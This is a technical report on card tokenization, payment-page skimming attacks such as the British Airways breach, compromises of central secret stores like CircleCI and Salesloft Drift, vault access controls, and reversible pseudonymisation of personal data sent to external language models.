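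| What happens to card data in the reply | VGS replaces it if a filter covers the field | Basis Theory returns it | Basis Theory returns it, unless the merchant's code removes it | Stripe removes what it identifies |

Stripe's restrictions reduce flexibility. A developer can try Basis Theory's ephemeral proxy with a new partner in minutes, whereas Stripe's staff must first configure the destination. This requirement is a small inconvenience for a merchant with three processors that rarely change, but it would make work much harder for a business that sends data to hundreds of small partners.

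### The password that the client still holds

An alias is not valuable on its own, according to the VGS client documentation in RubyDoc.info's *Module*. But the hotel's server also holds the proxy's username and password, and the combination is valuable. VGS tells customers to treat these credentials like an API key.

If a thief takes over the booking server and gets both, the damage depends on the hotel's routes. With a single narrow route, the thief can send cards to Checkout.com but cannot easily read them. The thief may be able to make charges there, just as a thief might with a storage token and the hotel's login to its processor. With an open route, the thief can copy every card that the aliases refer to.

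The password can leak in more ordinary ways. VGS advises customers to keep secrets out of URLs, yet the proxy address it tells them to use is a URL that contains the username and password. That URL does not go to Checkout.com, but it can end up in a configuration file, a developer's command history or a program's debugging output. Many developers will also store it in an environment variable, a setting that programs on a server can read when they start, because VGS points out that many programming tools then use the proxy automatically.

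Another risk is that VGS's sample code for the Go programming language turns off the check that the server's certificate is genuine. If the hotel copied that line into its live system, an attacker who could intercept its traffic could pose as the proxy and collect the password along with the aliases.

VGS also suggests an alternative for customers whose servers already sit behind a proxy. The customer points an inbound route at the outside company and adds a reveal filter. The sample command includes no username or password, so unless the customer adds another check, anyone who knows the address and has an alias could make VGS send the real value to that company. VGS describes the arrangement as suitable for testing and development.

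The hotel is still better off protecting one password than 100,000 card numbers, because it can change the password itself, whereas replacing stolen card numbers would require the help of every bank that issued them. VGS's *Outbound Access Credentials* explains how to change the password. An administrator generates a second username and password, which VGS shows only once, and distributes them to every application that uses the proxy. The administrator then deactivates the old pair and checks that everything still works. If an application has stopped working, the administrator can reactivate the old pair while fixing the problem. Once everything works without the old pair, the administrator deletes it.

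The hotel's server usually holds another secret besides the proxy password. Checkout.com must identify the sender of the payment, so the hotel has to supply a Checkout.com API key. Basis Theory forwards this key in the request's headers, and Stripe requires the merchant to send it with each request. Both services hide the card number from the hotel's server but leave the API key there. VGS routes can add or change headers, so a merchant could in principle have the proxy supply the key as well.

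## The British Airways breach and theft before tokenization

A vault can protect a card number only after receiving it. The customer first types the number into a web page, and a thief who can change the page can copy it there. An attacker did this to British Airways in 2018. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, investigated and fined the airline. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2020) describes the attack, with some technical details redacted.

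### From a contractor's password to the payment page

On 22 June 2018, the attacker logged in to the airline's network with the username and password of a Swissport employee in Trinidad and Tobago. Swissport, a contractor, provided cargo services and used a remote-access gateway to reach a few of the airline's applications. The airline's policy required a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, for all remote access. But 13 of the 243 applications on the gateway lacked this check, including the one the attacker used.

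The attacker then broke out of the gateway into the wider network, though the airline never conclusively established how. The attacker found a file there containing an administrator's username and password in plain text, which gave almost unrestricted control over that part of the network.

On 26 July, the attacker reached log files containing card details, also in plain text, from customers who had made redemption bookings, which use loyalty points. Developers had built the logging feature for testing and forgotten to turn it off when the system went live, so it had been recording card details since December 2015. The system kept each log for 95 days, which limited the theft to about 108,000 cards. Most entries included the security code, despite the ban on storing it.

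The attacker also found the code for the airline's website and edited one of its JavaScript files, which run in the customer's browser. From 21 August, whenever a customer entered card details, the altered script sent a copy to BAways.com, a site the attacker controlled. The booking went through as usual. The notice does not specify whether the script copied each keystroke or waited until the customer submitted the form.

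The script ran for 15 days. On 5 September, an outsider told the airline that its website was sending data to BAways.com, and the airline neutralised the code within 90 minutes.

The ICO estimated that the breach potentially affected about 429,612 people. The attacker may have obtained the name, address, card number and security code of 244,000 customers, the card number and security code of another 77,000, and only the card number of 108,000 more. The other 612 were members of the airline's loyalty club whose usernames and PINs were exposed. The notice does not count the script's victims separately. Its figures for the logs are hard to reconcile, because it says most of the 108,000 logged cards had security codes but gives the same figure for customers who may have had only their card number taken.

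In July 2019, the regulator proposed fining British Airways £183.39 million, but in October 2020 it fined the airline £20 million. Only £4 million of the reduction was for the pandemic. Before applying it, the regulator had lowered its starting point to £30 million and taken off 20% for mitigating factors, such as the airline's prompt response. British Airways had objected that the proposed fine relied on its turnover and on an unpublished internal procedure, and the regulator agreed to disregard that procedure. The airline did not admit liability.

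### Why a token would have come too late

Suppose the guest types a card number into a form on the hotel's own website. The number passes through four stages:

1. The browser holds the digits in a field on the page, where any script on the page can read them.
2. The browser encrypts the number and sends it to the hotel.
3. The hotel's server sends the number to the processor for approval.
4. The processor returns a token, and the hotel discards the number.

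A script like the one on the British Airways site steals card details in the browser, before they are tokenized, so even a well-designed token can't prevent the theft. An inbound proxy and encryption between the browser and the server also act too late to prevent it.

Tokenizing the card numbers earlier might have protected the airline's logs, however. If a proxy had replaced the numbers before they reached the airline's servers, the forgotten test feature would have recorded aliases. Following the PCI Council's advice to limit card numbers to the capture point and the vault would also have kept them out of those logs, but it leaves the capture point exposed. The same is true of any scheme in which someone must first enter the secret, including an AI agent's credential store.

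### Hosted payment fields

A business such as a hotel can avoid handling card numbers by using hosted fields. The hotel's page contains an iframe, a rectangle in which the browser displays a page from another website, in this case the payment company's. The card fields match the rest of the hotel's page, but the guest types the digits into the payment company's page. When the guest clicks "Pay", code in the iframe sends the card number directly to the payment company and gives the hotel's page a token.

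Under the browser's same-origin policy, a script from one origin cannot read a page from another, even when one page sits inside the other. An origin is the combination of a site's protocol, domain name and port, such as `https://hotel.example` on the standard port. The payment company's frame has a different origin from the hotel's page, so the hotel's scripts cannot read the card digits in it.

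The following table compares hosted fields with the other arrangements:

| What the thief does | Hotel's server requests the token | Inbound proxy creates an alias | Hosted fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the booking database | Gets tokens | Gets aliases | Gets tokens |
| Reads a log of requests to the hotel | Gets card numbers | Gets aliases | Gets tokens |
| Adds a script that reads the card fields | Gets card numbers | Gets card numbers | Gets nothing |
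| Adds a script that shows a false card form | Gets card numbers | Gets card numbers | Gets card numbers |

The last row shows the limit of the same-origin policy. Report URI's *Fake Payment Fields* (2026) explains that a script on the shop's page can still remove the frame, hide it or draw other fields beside it without reading anything inside it, because the shop controls the layout of its own page. The guest can't spot the fraud by checking the web address or the padlock, since the page does come from the hotel.

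### False forms on real shops

Security companies use the word "skimmer" for a program that copies card details from web pages. They also use the name Magecart, which first referred to criminal groups that attacked shops running Magento software, according to the security company Silent Push.

In *Stripe API Skimming Campaign*, Fortuna, Alves and Marrucho (2025) traced one set of skimmers to 49 shops. The attackers probably used weaknesses in WooCommerce, WordPress and similar shop software to plant a short script disguised as Google Analytics. This script loaded another, which fetched a skimmer tailored to the shop.

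On the payment page, the skimmer hid Stripe's frame, laid a copy over it, and replaced the "Place Order" button with its own. After the customer entered card details, the skimmer used an old Stripe interface to check whether the card was valid. If it was, the skimmer sent the details to the attackers and showed an error message prompting the customer to reload the page. It also left a marker in the browser so that it would not run again, and the customer could then pay through the real form.

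The validity check helped the skimmer avoid detection, because security researchers often test payment pages with invalid card numbers and the skimmer sent nothing to the attackers when someone entered one.

Fortuna and colleagues found some of the victims through the attackers' own server, which chose which skimmer to send based on the shop address that the browser reported. The researchers sent it the addresses of many shops and noted which ones received a skimmer. They considered their count of 49 shops an underestimate. The attacks dated back to at least 20 August 2024, and by the time of the report, 15 of the shops had removed the scripts or were no longer under active attack. The report includes no estimate of how many cards the attackers stole. The method it describes does not depend on a flaw in Stripe, and one of the fake forms imitated Square, another payment company. The researchers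 work for Jscrambler, which sells protection against skimmers.

A skimmer can steal card details without showing an error message that might make the customer suspicious. *When the Ad Is Real but the Checkout Is a Trap*, by Bondartsov, Chuiko and colleagues, describes a fake form on more than 15 shops that saved the card number as the customer typed it. When the customer placed the order, the skimmer sent the details to the attackers and let the purchase go through. The attackers hosted the skimmer on 102 domains, so blocking one did little to stop it.

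Another skimmer shows its form before the customer reaches the real checkout. Sansec's *SVG Onload Tag Hides Magecart Skimmer on 99 Stores* (2026) reports that attackers infected nearly 100 Magento shops in the early hours of 7 April 2026, although its victim counts for the attackers' six domains add up to only 76. When a shopper clicks the checkout button, a full-screen form headed "Secure Checkout" appears. After filling it in, the shopper arrives at the real checkout and has to enter the details again. The skimmer never touches the payment company's frame, so it should work just as well on a shop that sends customers to the payment company's own website.

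### Two requirements for payment-page scripts

PCI DSS has two requirements intended to prevent or detect such changes. The PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC) gave merchants until 31 March 2025 to adopt them, as it reminded listeners in PCI SSC's *Coffee with the Council Podcast* (2025). Until then they were only best practice. Zitomer and Man, in *6.4.3 and 11.6.1 Now What*, summarise them as follows:

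- **Requirement 6.4.3** tells merchants to keep an inventory of the scripts on their payment pages, with a written justification for each. They must also confirm that every script is authorised and ensure its integrity, meaning that nobody has tampered with it.
- **Requirement 11.6.1** calls for alerts about unauthorised changes to those scripts, or to the page's security-related HTTP headers, as the customer's browser receives them. These headers can, for example, tell the browser which sites it may load scripts from.

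The hotel is responsible for the scripts on its own page, even if the card fields are in a frame. The payment company is responsible for the scripts inside the frame, according to Securitm's *Requirement 11*, which reproduces the text of the standard.

An inventory alone would not have exposed the British Airways script, because the attacker had altered a file that the airline already trusted. An integrity check could have caught the change. In 2018, PCI DSS already required software to compare critical files at least once a week, though a weekly check could have left the script running for up to seven days. The ICO found that the airline had no measure for detecting unauthorised changes to its website code, only a formal approval process, which the attacker bypassed.

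The inventory is more useful against a new script from a trusted source. Many shops use a tag manager, a service that lets marketing staff add scripts to a website without changing its code. In the attack that Report URI tracked, someone abused a shop's Google Tag Manager account to add a script that replaced Stripe's card fields. A rule that allows scripts from Google would let that script through, but an inventory of individual scripts would show that nobody had approved it. Report URI sells this kind of monitoring. It also suggests checking that the payment company's frame is present and has the expected size once the page has loaded.

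Merchants also need to check the page that customers receive. The skimmer that Silent Push analysed deleted itself if it detected the toolbar that WordPress displays to logged-in administrators. A shop owner who inspected the checkout while logged in would have seen nothing wrong. The skimmer on the Magento shops hid all its code in a one-pixel image element in the page, so a scanner that looked only for links to outside script files would miss it.

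### The January 2025 change to the questionnaire

Many online merchants that leave payment to another company can use a short form, Self-Assessment Questionnaire A (SAQ A), to assess their own compliance. They qualify only if they do not store, process or transmit card data electronically on their own systems. A hotel with hosted fields might qualify, but it cannot use SAQ A for card payments taken at a front-desk terminal.

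Two months before the deadline, the council removed both requirements from SAQ A, along with a related requirement for a risk analysis. SecurityMetrics' *Big Changes for SAQ A* (2025) quotes the council as citing feedback about how complex the two requirements were to implement. PCI SSC's *Important Updates Announced for Merchants Validating to Self-Assessment Questionnaire A* (2025) added the condition that merchants using the form must confirm their site is "not susceptible" to script attacks that could harm their online sales systems. The council retired the previous version of the form on 31 March 2025.

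The wording of the condition confused merchants. SecurityMetrics' *Further Clarification on SAQ A Updates* lists questions such as whether "site" meant the payment page or the whole website, and how a merchant could vouch for elements that a payment company supplied. Davis Wright Tremaine's *PCI SSC Clarifies Obligations for Ecommerce Merchants That Outsource Payment Card Processing* (2025) also says it is unclear how merchants were supposed to confirm that they met the condition for outsourced operations.

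In *SAQ A, Requirements 6.4.3 &amp; 11.6.1*, Compass IT Compliance compares the condition to an honour system and asks what would stop merchants from ticking the box without checking anything. The company also considers it inconsistent that a larger merchant with a similar website still appears to need both controls, because they remain in the longer questionnaires and the full assessment report.

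TrustedSec's *The Hidden Trap in the PCI DSS SAQ A Changes* (2025) raises the opposite concern, that the change could make compliance harder. A merchant that cannot confirm the condition does not qualify for SAQ A and may have to complete a longer questionnaire, which would bring back the two requirements along with many others. According to its *Navigating SAQ A Changes*, Jscrambler argued that meeting the two requirements was still the best way to satisfy the condition. If so, the change saved merchants little work, but Jscrambler has a commercial interest in the argument because it sells a product for this purpose.

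The council replied on 28 February 2025 with an FAQ entry, PCI SSC's *How does an e-commerce merchant meet the SAQ A eligibility criteria*. It gives merchants two options. They can protect the payment page with techniques such as those in the two requirements, either themselves or through another company. Or they can get confirmation from their payment company that its product, if installed as instructed, protects the page from script attacks. The condition applies only to merchants that embed a payment form in their own page, not to those that redirect customers to the payment company's website.

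The answer resolves most of the confusion. It refers to the merchant's "webpage" rather than its site, and it treats reasonable protective measures as enough, where the original wording seemed to require a guarantee that no merchant could honestly give. It does less about the honour system, because merchants still assess themselves. The second option at least moves the technical work to payment companies, which are better equipped for it than a small hotel. But a payment company's frame cannot read the page around it, so to detect a false form, the company would need to run its own script on the hotel's page, where an attacker's script might interfere with it.

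The exemption for redirects is harder to justify. A hotel that redirects its guests doesn't have to confirm anything, but an attacker who can change its website could show guests a fake card form before redirecting them.

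## Central secret stores as targets and the control of detokenization

Tokenization moves card numbers from many merchants' systems into a single data vault. The PCI Security Standards Council warns that the vault attracts attackers and that a thief who compromises it may compromise the entire tokenization system. The Council therefore says the vault may need more protection than PCI DSS requires.

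In a hypothetical example, 100 hotels each store 10,000 cards and each has a 5% chance of a breach in any year, so thieves get 50,000 cards a year on average. If the hotels move all one million cards to a vault with a 1% chance of a breach, the average falls to 10,000, but a breach, though rare, would expose every card at once. The vault's risk is also hard to estimate from the hotels' record, because a larger prize attracts more capable attackers.

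The cases below involve stores of passwords and keys. They show how central stores fail, but not how often thieves break into payment vaults.

### CircleCI and the stolen login

CircleCI tests and releases software for other companies. This requires access to their systems, so many customers stored their keys with CircleCI. According to CircleCI (2023), malware infected an engineer's laptop on 16 December 2022, and the company's antivirus software missed it. The malware stole a session cookie, which keeps a browser logged in. The engineer had already completed a two-factor login, so the attacker could use the cookie to impersonate the engineer without completing one.

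The engineer's job included creating access tokens for CircleCI's live systems. The attacker used this privilege to reach several databases and, on 22 December, copied customers' keys and other secrets. CircleCI had encrypted the stored data, but the attacker took the encryption keys from a running program.

The council's 2015 guidelines call for encrypting the PANs in a card vault, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2015) notes. Encryption protects a stolen backup better than a running system, because a service that supplies secrets on demand must be able to decrypt them.

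CircleCI learned of the problem when a customer reported suspicious activity on 29 December. On 4 January 2023, it told customers to replace every secret they had stored with it. CircleCI could revoke the tokens for its own service within hours, but replacing customers' GitHub tokens took a week, partly because GitHub limits how many requests a company can send. Amazon Web Services (AWS) emailed customers lists of keys that the attacker might have, according to *CircleCI security alert* (Zuber, 2023).

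Customers had to replace many other secrets themselves. CircleCI released a script to help them list what they had stored, evidently because some of them didn't know. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Incident on 2023-01-05* (2023) reports that the ministry's cloud team finished repairs on 1 February, four weeks after the announcement.

When CircleCI published its report on 13 January, fewer than five customers had told it about intruders in their other systems. The harm may have been greater than this number indicates, because CircleCI could not see how anyone used the stolen keys elsewhere and relied on customers to find and report misuse.

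### Drift and access to other companies' data

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that let Drift use customers' accounts at other services, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and support records. Unlike the tokens that stand in for card numbers, these were real credentials.

Salesloft's *Trust Center* describes an attacker who had access to the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025 and searched it for secrets. The attacker then entered Drift's AWS environment and took customers' OAuth tokens. In September, Salesloft had still not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account, according to CyberScoop.

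From 8 to 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the main aim was to find more credentials in the exported records. Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* quotes Larsen as referring to "over 700 potentially impacted organizations", whereas SC Media (2025) reports that more than 700 were actually affected.

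Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, found that the attacker logged in to its Salesforce account on 12 August. Over the next two days, the attacker counted records, studied how the support team worked and looked up Salesforce's limits on API requests. On 17 August, the attacker exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes and then deleted the export job to hide the theft.

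Some of Cloudflare's customers had pasted keys into their support requests, so a credential stolen from a chatbot company exposed the keys of people who may never have used the chatbot. Cloudflare searched the stolen text, found 104 of its own API tokens and replaced them all, though it saw no suspicious use of them.

Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens centrally by changing the keys that Drift used to identify itself. Customers who had instead given Drift an API key had to revoke it at the service that issued it. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's access to Salesforce on 20 August, but eight days later Google warned that the attacker had also used tokens for Drift's email connection. Google advised customers to treat every credential connected to Drift as compromised. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and restored it on 16 September.

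### Flaws in the vault software

A company that runs its own vault instead of sharing one may still use the same software as thousands of others. In May 2025, the identity security firm Cyata privately reported 14 flaws in two widely used products for storing passwords and keys, according to The Hacker News (2025). Cyata lists nine in HashiCorp Vault and five in CyberArk's Conjur.

The worst flaws let an attacker run programs on the vault and take it over, in some cases without a valid login. Others weakened individual checks by letting an attacker reuse a one-time code or bypass the lockout that follows repeated wrong passwords.

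Cyata calls all 14 flaws high-severity, but only six score 7.0 or more, the threshold for "high" on the usual ten-point scale. Cyata also sells security products, so it benefits from alarm about vaults. The most serious flaws still deserve attention, because three score 9.1.

CyberArk announced patches on 15 July and said it knew of no attacks that exploited the flaws, according to SecurityWeek. Cyata published its findings in August. Customers could already fix the flaws by updating, but those who had not done so were now at greater risk because attackers could read about them.

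### Stealing the vault or using it

The CircleCI attacker copied both the secrets and the keys that protected them. CircleCI could then neither slow the attacker down nor see which secrets the attacker read. The same would be true of a thief who copied a card vault and its keys, or who stole the key of a vaultless system.

A thief can also misuse someone else's right to detokenize, without breaking into the vault. If the thief takes over the hotel's booking server, the server's requests to the vault still look genuine. Encryption inside the vault does not help, because the vault decrypts card numbers for any application with permission. However, the thief has to request the card numbers through the vault, which can refuse, delay or record each request.

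The Drift attacker did both. The attacker stole a store of credentials from Salesloft, then used them to make requests to Salesforce as Drift, without breaking into Salesforce's own systems.

Patches, encryption and tight limits on staff access make the vault harder to steal, but they do little to stop a thief with a working API key. The key's permissions determine what that thief can reach.

### Permission to use a card without reading it

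Basis Theory's *Access Controls* describes how the company assigns these permissions. Each piece of a merchant's software has its own entry, called an application, with its own API key. The hotel's booking server and support desk would be separate applications.

Basis Theory has separate permissions for using tokens in services such as its proxy and for reading them. The booking server needs only `token:use`, which lets the proxy put a card number into a payment request. The support desk needs `token:read`, which lets the application retrieve the stored data. Basis Theory masks that data by default, so staff might see only the last four digits. If the hotel has not defined a mask, they see none of it.

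Letting the card be used but not read protects it only if the hotel also controls where the proxy can send it, and an ephemeral proxy lets the caller choose the destination.

A merchant that wants finer control can write access rules. Basis Theory's *Access Rules* defines three results: "redact" removes the data, "mask" returns the masked version and "reveal" returns the original. Each rule covers a container, which is like a folder for tokens, and any containers inside it. In an example from Basis Theory, a single application gets redacted data for government users and full data for employees.

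The order of the rules matters because Basis Theory applies the first one that matches:

| Priority | Container | Permission | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `/pci/high/` | `token:read` | Mask |
| 2 | `/pci/` | `token:read` | Reveal |

Here the application sees masked data from `/pci/high/` and full data from the rest of `/pci/`. If an administrator swaps the priorities, the broader rule matches first and reveals everything. If no rule matches, Basis Theory refuses the request.

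Containers can also limit how much a single stolen key exposes. Suppose a group of 50 hotels stores one million cards, divided equally among 50 containers. If each hotel's application can use only its own container, a thief with one hotel's key can reach 20,000 cards. If the group grants `token:use` without an access rule, the permission covers all one million.

A merchant can go further and grant access to one card at a time. Basis Theory offers sessions, which expire after three minutes by default and can be limited to a single token. The merchant's server authorises each session, so it must check that the person requesting access is entitled to that card. Otherwise, a guest who learned another guest's token ID might be able to access that guest's card.

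### Where the key works and who can change the rules

By default, anyone who copies a Basis Theory API key can use it from any computer. The hotel can restrict the key to an allowlist of up to ten IP addresses or ranges, and Basis Theory rejects requests from anywhere else. A similar restriction might have helped Drift's customers. Salesloft published the IP addresses that Drift normally used and told customers to treat successful logins from any others as suspect.

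An allowlist does not stop a thief who works from the hotel's own server. It can also fail if the hotel adds Basis Theory's addresses, perhaps to make the hotel's proxy code work. Every customer's proxy code uses those addresses, so a thief could open a Basis Theory account and use the stolen key in proxy code there. Basis Theory recommends separate credentials for proxy code.

The hotel also has to protect the power to grant permissions. A management application cannot read cards directly, but it can create another application that can. A thief with a management key could create an application with a "reveal" rule for every card. The CircleCI engineer posed a similar risk because the engineer's job included creating access tokens.

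The PCI Security Standards Council recommends separating duties so that people who use or administer tokens have no access to card numbers. The hotel would therefore keep the management key away from the booking team and require a second person to approve any rule that reveals data. Basis Theory also recommends an allowlist for management keys. These measures slow down routine changes, but a hotel should rarely need to change who can read card numbers.

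### How long it takes to extract a million cards

Suppose a thief has the hotel group's API key, a list of all one million tokens and a destination that returns the card numbers. At the limit of 20 tokens per request described earlier, the thief needs 50,000 requests. Basis Theory's *Platform Limits* gives a lower default detokenization quota of five tokens, which Basis Theory can adjust for each customer.

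The same page gives a rate of 100 requests per minute for older API keys. An older page, Basis Theory's *Rate Limits*, gives 500 requests per ten seconds for its proxy endpoint. The table shows how long the theft would take at each rate if nobody stopped it:

| Tokens per request | Requests needed | At 100 requests per minute | At 500 requests per 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50,000 | 8 hours 20 minutes | 16 minutes 40 seconds |
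| 5 | 200,000 | 33 hours 20 minutes | 1 hour 7 minutes |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 6 days 23 hours | 5 hours 33 minutes |

Basis Theory sets these limits to keep its service fast and consistent, so they are far above what a hotel group might need. A group that charges 300 cards in its busiest hour averages five per minute. At 20 tokens per request, the slower limit allows 2,000 cards per minute and the faster one 60,000.

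A limit based on the group's own needs would work better. If the vault released only 20 cards per minute, four times the busiest average, the theft would take almost 35 days. A payment usually needs one card, so the group could also ask for a limit of one token per request. But a sudden rush of bookings could reach the limit and delay real payments.

### When the alert fires

The PCI Security Standards Council notes that some tokenization systems can alert staff to abnormal requests and automatically slow or reject them. The hotel group might set an alert for more than 1,000 cards in an hour, over three times its busiest hour. At 20 tokens per request and a steady pace, the thief would trigger the alert after about 30 seconds at the slower limit and about one second at the faster one.

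The number of cards the thief gets then depends on the speed of the response. If staff disable the key 15 minutes after the alert, the thief has about 31,000 cards at the slower limit and 901,000 at the faster one. If the system blocks the key automatically, the thief gets little more than 1,000 at either rate. The attacker in the Cloudflare case needed just over three minutes, so an alert that a person has to read may come too late.

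Automatic blocking also has a drawback, because a false alarm would stop every payment that uses the key. The group could reduce the disruption by giving each hotel its own key. It could also block only the requests above the threshold while staff investigate.

A careful thief can stay below the threshold. Cloudflare's attacker checked the API limits before exporting anything. If the thief takes 700 cards an hour, the total stays within 1,000 even when the hotels are busiest, and the theft takes about 60 days. A second alert on the daily total would help. If the group charges 3,000 cards on a busy day and sets that alert at 5,000, a thief can take only 2,000 that day without exceeding it. At that rate, the theft takes 500 days.

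The group could also add 100 decoy bookings, whose tokens no real payment would use, and set an alert for any request that includes one. A thief who works through the million tokens in random order would hit a decoy after about 10,000 cards on average, which would take around 14 hours at 700 cards an hour. Decoys only work if the thief cannot tell them from real bookings.

### Logs and recovery

After a theft, the hotel group needs to know which cards the thief obtained. Basis Theory keeps logs for 24 hours by default, which is often too short. CircleCI heard from its customer a week after the attacker copied the data, and Cloudflare learned of the Drift theft six days after the export. The group should arrange longer retention or copy its logs to another system, where a thief with the vault's keys cannot delete them.

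The PCI Security Standards Council suggests several responses to a compromise. The vault can reject detokenization requests from suspect systems, which stops a thief who is still using a stolen key. The merchant can replace its tokens so that a copied list no longer works. The vault's operator can also re-encrypt the PANs with new keys, which helps if a thief has the old keys but has not yet copied the data. If the thief has both the keys and the data, re-encryption does not protect the stolen copy, and the card numbers remain usable until the issuers replace them.

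## Replacing personal data in prompts and restoring it in answers

Hotels also hold personal data that never enters a card vault, such as guests' names, phone numbers and complaints. If a hotel uses an outside company's language model to draft replies to guests' emails, that company receives the emails and may keep them. To limit this, the hotel can run a program on its own computers that replaces personal details with stand-ins before an email leaves, then puts the originals back into the model's answer. This is called reversible pseudonymisation.

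An alias-reveal proxy gives the recipient the real value. Here the recipient is the language model, which must work with the stand-in, and only the hotel receives the real value.

### One complaint, there and back

Suppose a guest writes: "This is Helen Marsh, phone 555-0142. I'm 66, and you give guests over 65 a discount, but you charged me the full rate on 3 May. Please call me."

1. A detector, which may combine search patterns with a trained model, marks "Helen Marsh" as a name and "555-0142" as a phone number.
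2. The program replaces them with the labels `[NAME_1]` and `[PHONE_1]` and records which value each label stands for.
3. It sends the changed email to the outside model and asks for a reply.
4. The model writes a letter that begins "Dear [NAME_1]" and promises to refund the difference and call [PHONE_1].
5. The program replaces the labels with the originals, and the hotel sends the letter.

In step 4, the model may instead write "Dear Name 1". A program that searches only for the exact label will miss this, and the guest will get a letter addressed to Name 1. The model may also drop the phone number and write "we will call you soon". This is harmless in a letter to the guest, but a note asking the front desk to call her would be useless without the number.

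Some programs replace personal data with realistic stand-ins, so a guest named Helen Marsh might become "Joan Pike". If the model shortens this to "Ms Pike" and the program searches only for the full name, the real name isn't restored and the guest gets a letter addressed to Ms Pike. Staff would be more likely to notice the mistake if the stand-in were a label such as "[NAME_1]".

Card tokenization is easier than replacing personal data in prompts. The card number arrives in its own field, so the hotel's software doesn't have to search for it, and no system along the way rewrites the token. The processor doesn't have to reason about the digits, whereas the model needs some information about Helen Marsh's age to determine whether she qualifies for the discount.

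### Values the model has to use

In *Prϵϵmpt*, Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues (2025) divide sensitive values by what the model needs from them. They assume that only the format matters for names, phone numbers and card numbers. Their system, Preempt, replaces these values using format-preserving encryption (FPE) and decrypts them in the answer. To encrypt a name, it finds the first name and surname in two lists of 1,000, encrypts their positions as a single six-digit number and uses the result to look up another name.

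Preempt adds random noise to ages, salaries and other values that the model may calculate with. The noisy value is usually close to the original, so the provider learns roughly how old someone is but not their exact age. Preempt does not remove the noise afterwards because it keeps no record of the original values.

Results further from the true value are less likely. With the setting that Roy Chowdhury and colleagues used for ages, each extra year makes a result about 39% less likely. The age comes out unchanged about 24% of the time and within five years of the truth about 94% of the time. That is accurate enough for general advice about retirement, but Helen Marsh's age would come out as 65 or less about 38% of the time, and the model would then wrongly refuse her discount. The hotel would do better to check the age itself and tell the model only that she qualifies.

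Noise can also break the relationship between two values. If a prompt gives a monthly and an annual salary and Preempt changes each separately, the annual figure will no longer be 12 times the monthly one. The user can prevent this by specifying how the values are related, but Preempt cannot yet detect the relationship automatically.

The loss of quality depended on the task. Translation suffered little, because a sentence usually translates the same way whatever name it contains. Replacing names in English sentences lowered GPT-4o's score for similarity to a reference German translation from 0.287 to 0.278, on a scale from zero to one. But a changed value sometimes affected the rest of the translation. When Preempt changed a child's age from 9 to 11, the structure of the German sentence changed too.

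Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also asked models about summaries of books and films in which they had encrypted the characters' names. After Preempt restored the names, the similarity between each model's answers and its answers about the original text was 0.934 for GPT-4o and 0.839 for Llama-3, a smaller model. Calculations were more sensitive to altered data. On questions about companies' financial reports, GPT-4o's median error was zero without noise, about 4% with moderate noise and 40% with the strongest noise tested.

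In 31 fact-lookup tests, GPT-4 got every answer right when personal data was replaced using format-preserving encryption (FPE). Its accuracy fell to 71% with random strings from ordinary encryption, and to 77% when the replacements had the wrong length, such as a four-digit number in place of a five-digit postcode. The test was small and did not include labels that identify the type of missing data, such as `[POSTCODE_1]`, so it doesn't show that encrypted values work better than those labels.

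The experiments used FF3, which NIST had already proposed to remove. *Veil-Then-Reveal* (Elmahallawy, Shaaban and Carroll, 2026) uses FF1 to encrypt phone numbers, card numbers and dates. It replaces names, places, organisations and email addresses with realistic substitutes from lists, which it records in a vault on the user's device. It changes its keys for each session, so the provider cannot easily use the substitutes to link a person's conversations.

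Dates are difficult to replace because the model may need to know which came first. Elmahallawy and colleagues tested several methods on 97 documents that each contained two dates, using Llama-3.2-3B, a small model. Encrypting each date separately preserved their order in only 54% of the documents. Moving both dates by the same number of days always preserved the order, but a past event could end up with a future date, and the model got the tense right in only 5% of cases. When they also gave the model a false current date, moved by the same number of days, it got the tense right in 77% of cases, compared with 73% for the real dates.

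### Details that the detector misses

None of these methods protects a name that the detector misses. Elmahallawy and colleagues measured the share of personal details that reached the model in 664 prompts from the PUPA dataset. With no protection, 95.1% did. Their system reduced this to 27.0%, the same as another system that uses simple labels. Preempt let through 63.8%, mainly because it has no method for places, organisations or email addresses.

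Elmahallawy and colleagues' system leaked only 2.9% on 1,000 documents from a different dataset, so a vendor's leakage figure means little unless the test texts resemble the customer's own. Leakage can also be low because the program deleted much of the prompt. One method leaked just 6.5% on the PUPA prompts but kept only 62% of the words in each request, compared with 95% for Elmahallawy and colleagues' system. They ran these comparisons themselves, and their system did well.

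Longer documents make detection harder, because a single miss is enough to expose someone. If a detector finds 98% of personal details and its mistakes are independent, it will still miss at least one detail in 41% of documents that contain 26.

In *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, Beskorovainyi (2026) tested existing tools on documents of about this density. He generated 1,000 documents in UK English and 1,000 in Russian, including contracts, business letters and medical discharge summaries. A document counted as a leak if any complete name, number, address or organisation remained readable.

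| Tool | UK English documents with a leak | Russian documents with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| GLiNER Guard Omni | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Presidio | 61.1% | 87.1% |
| OpenAI privacy-filter | 81.1% | 97.0% |
| pii-guard | Not tested | 60.8% |
| Prompt Anonymizer | 100% | Not tested |

Some tools leaked partly because they don't look for certain kinds of data. OpenAI's filter does not look for organisations, and when Beskorovainyi ignored those, its leak rate on the UK documents fell to 33.0%. Untidy text caused many of the other leaks. GLiNER Guard leaked in 38.3% of clean UK documents but in 86.0% of those to which he had added typos, double spaces and unusual number formats. It sometimes hid a full name and then missed the same name in a signature. If Helen Marsh had signed her email "Mrs Marsh", a detector might have replaced her name in the first line and sent the signature unchanged.

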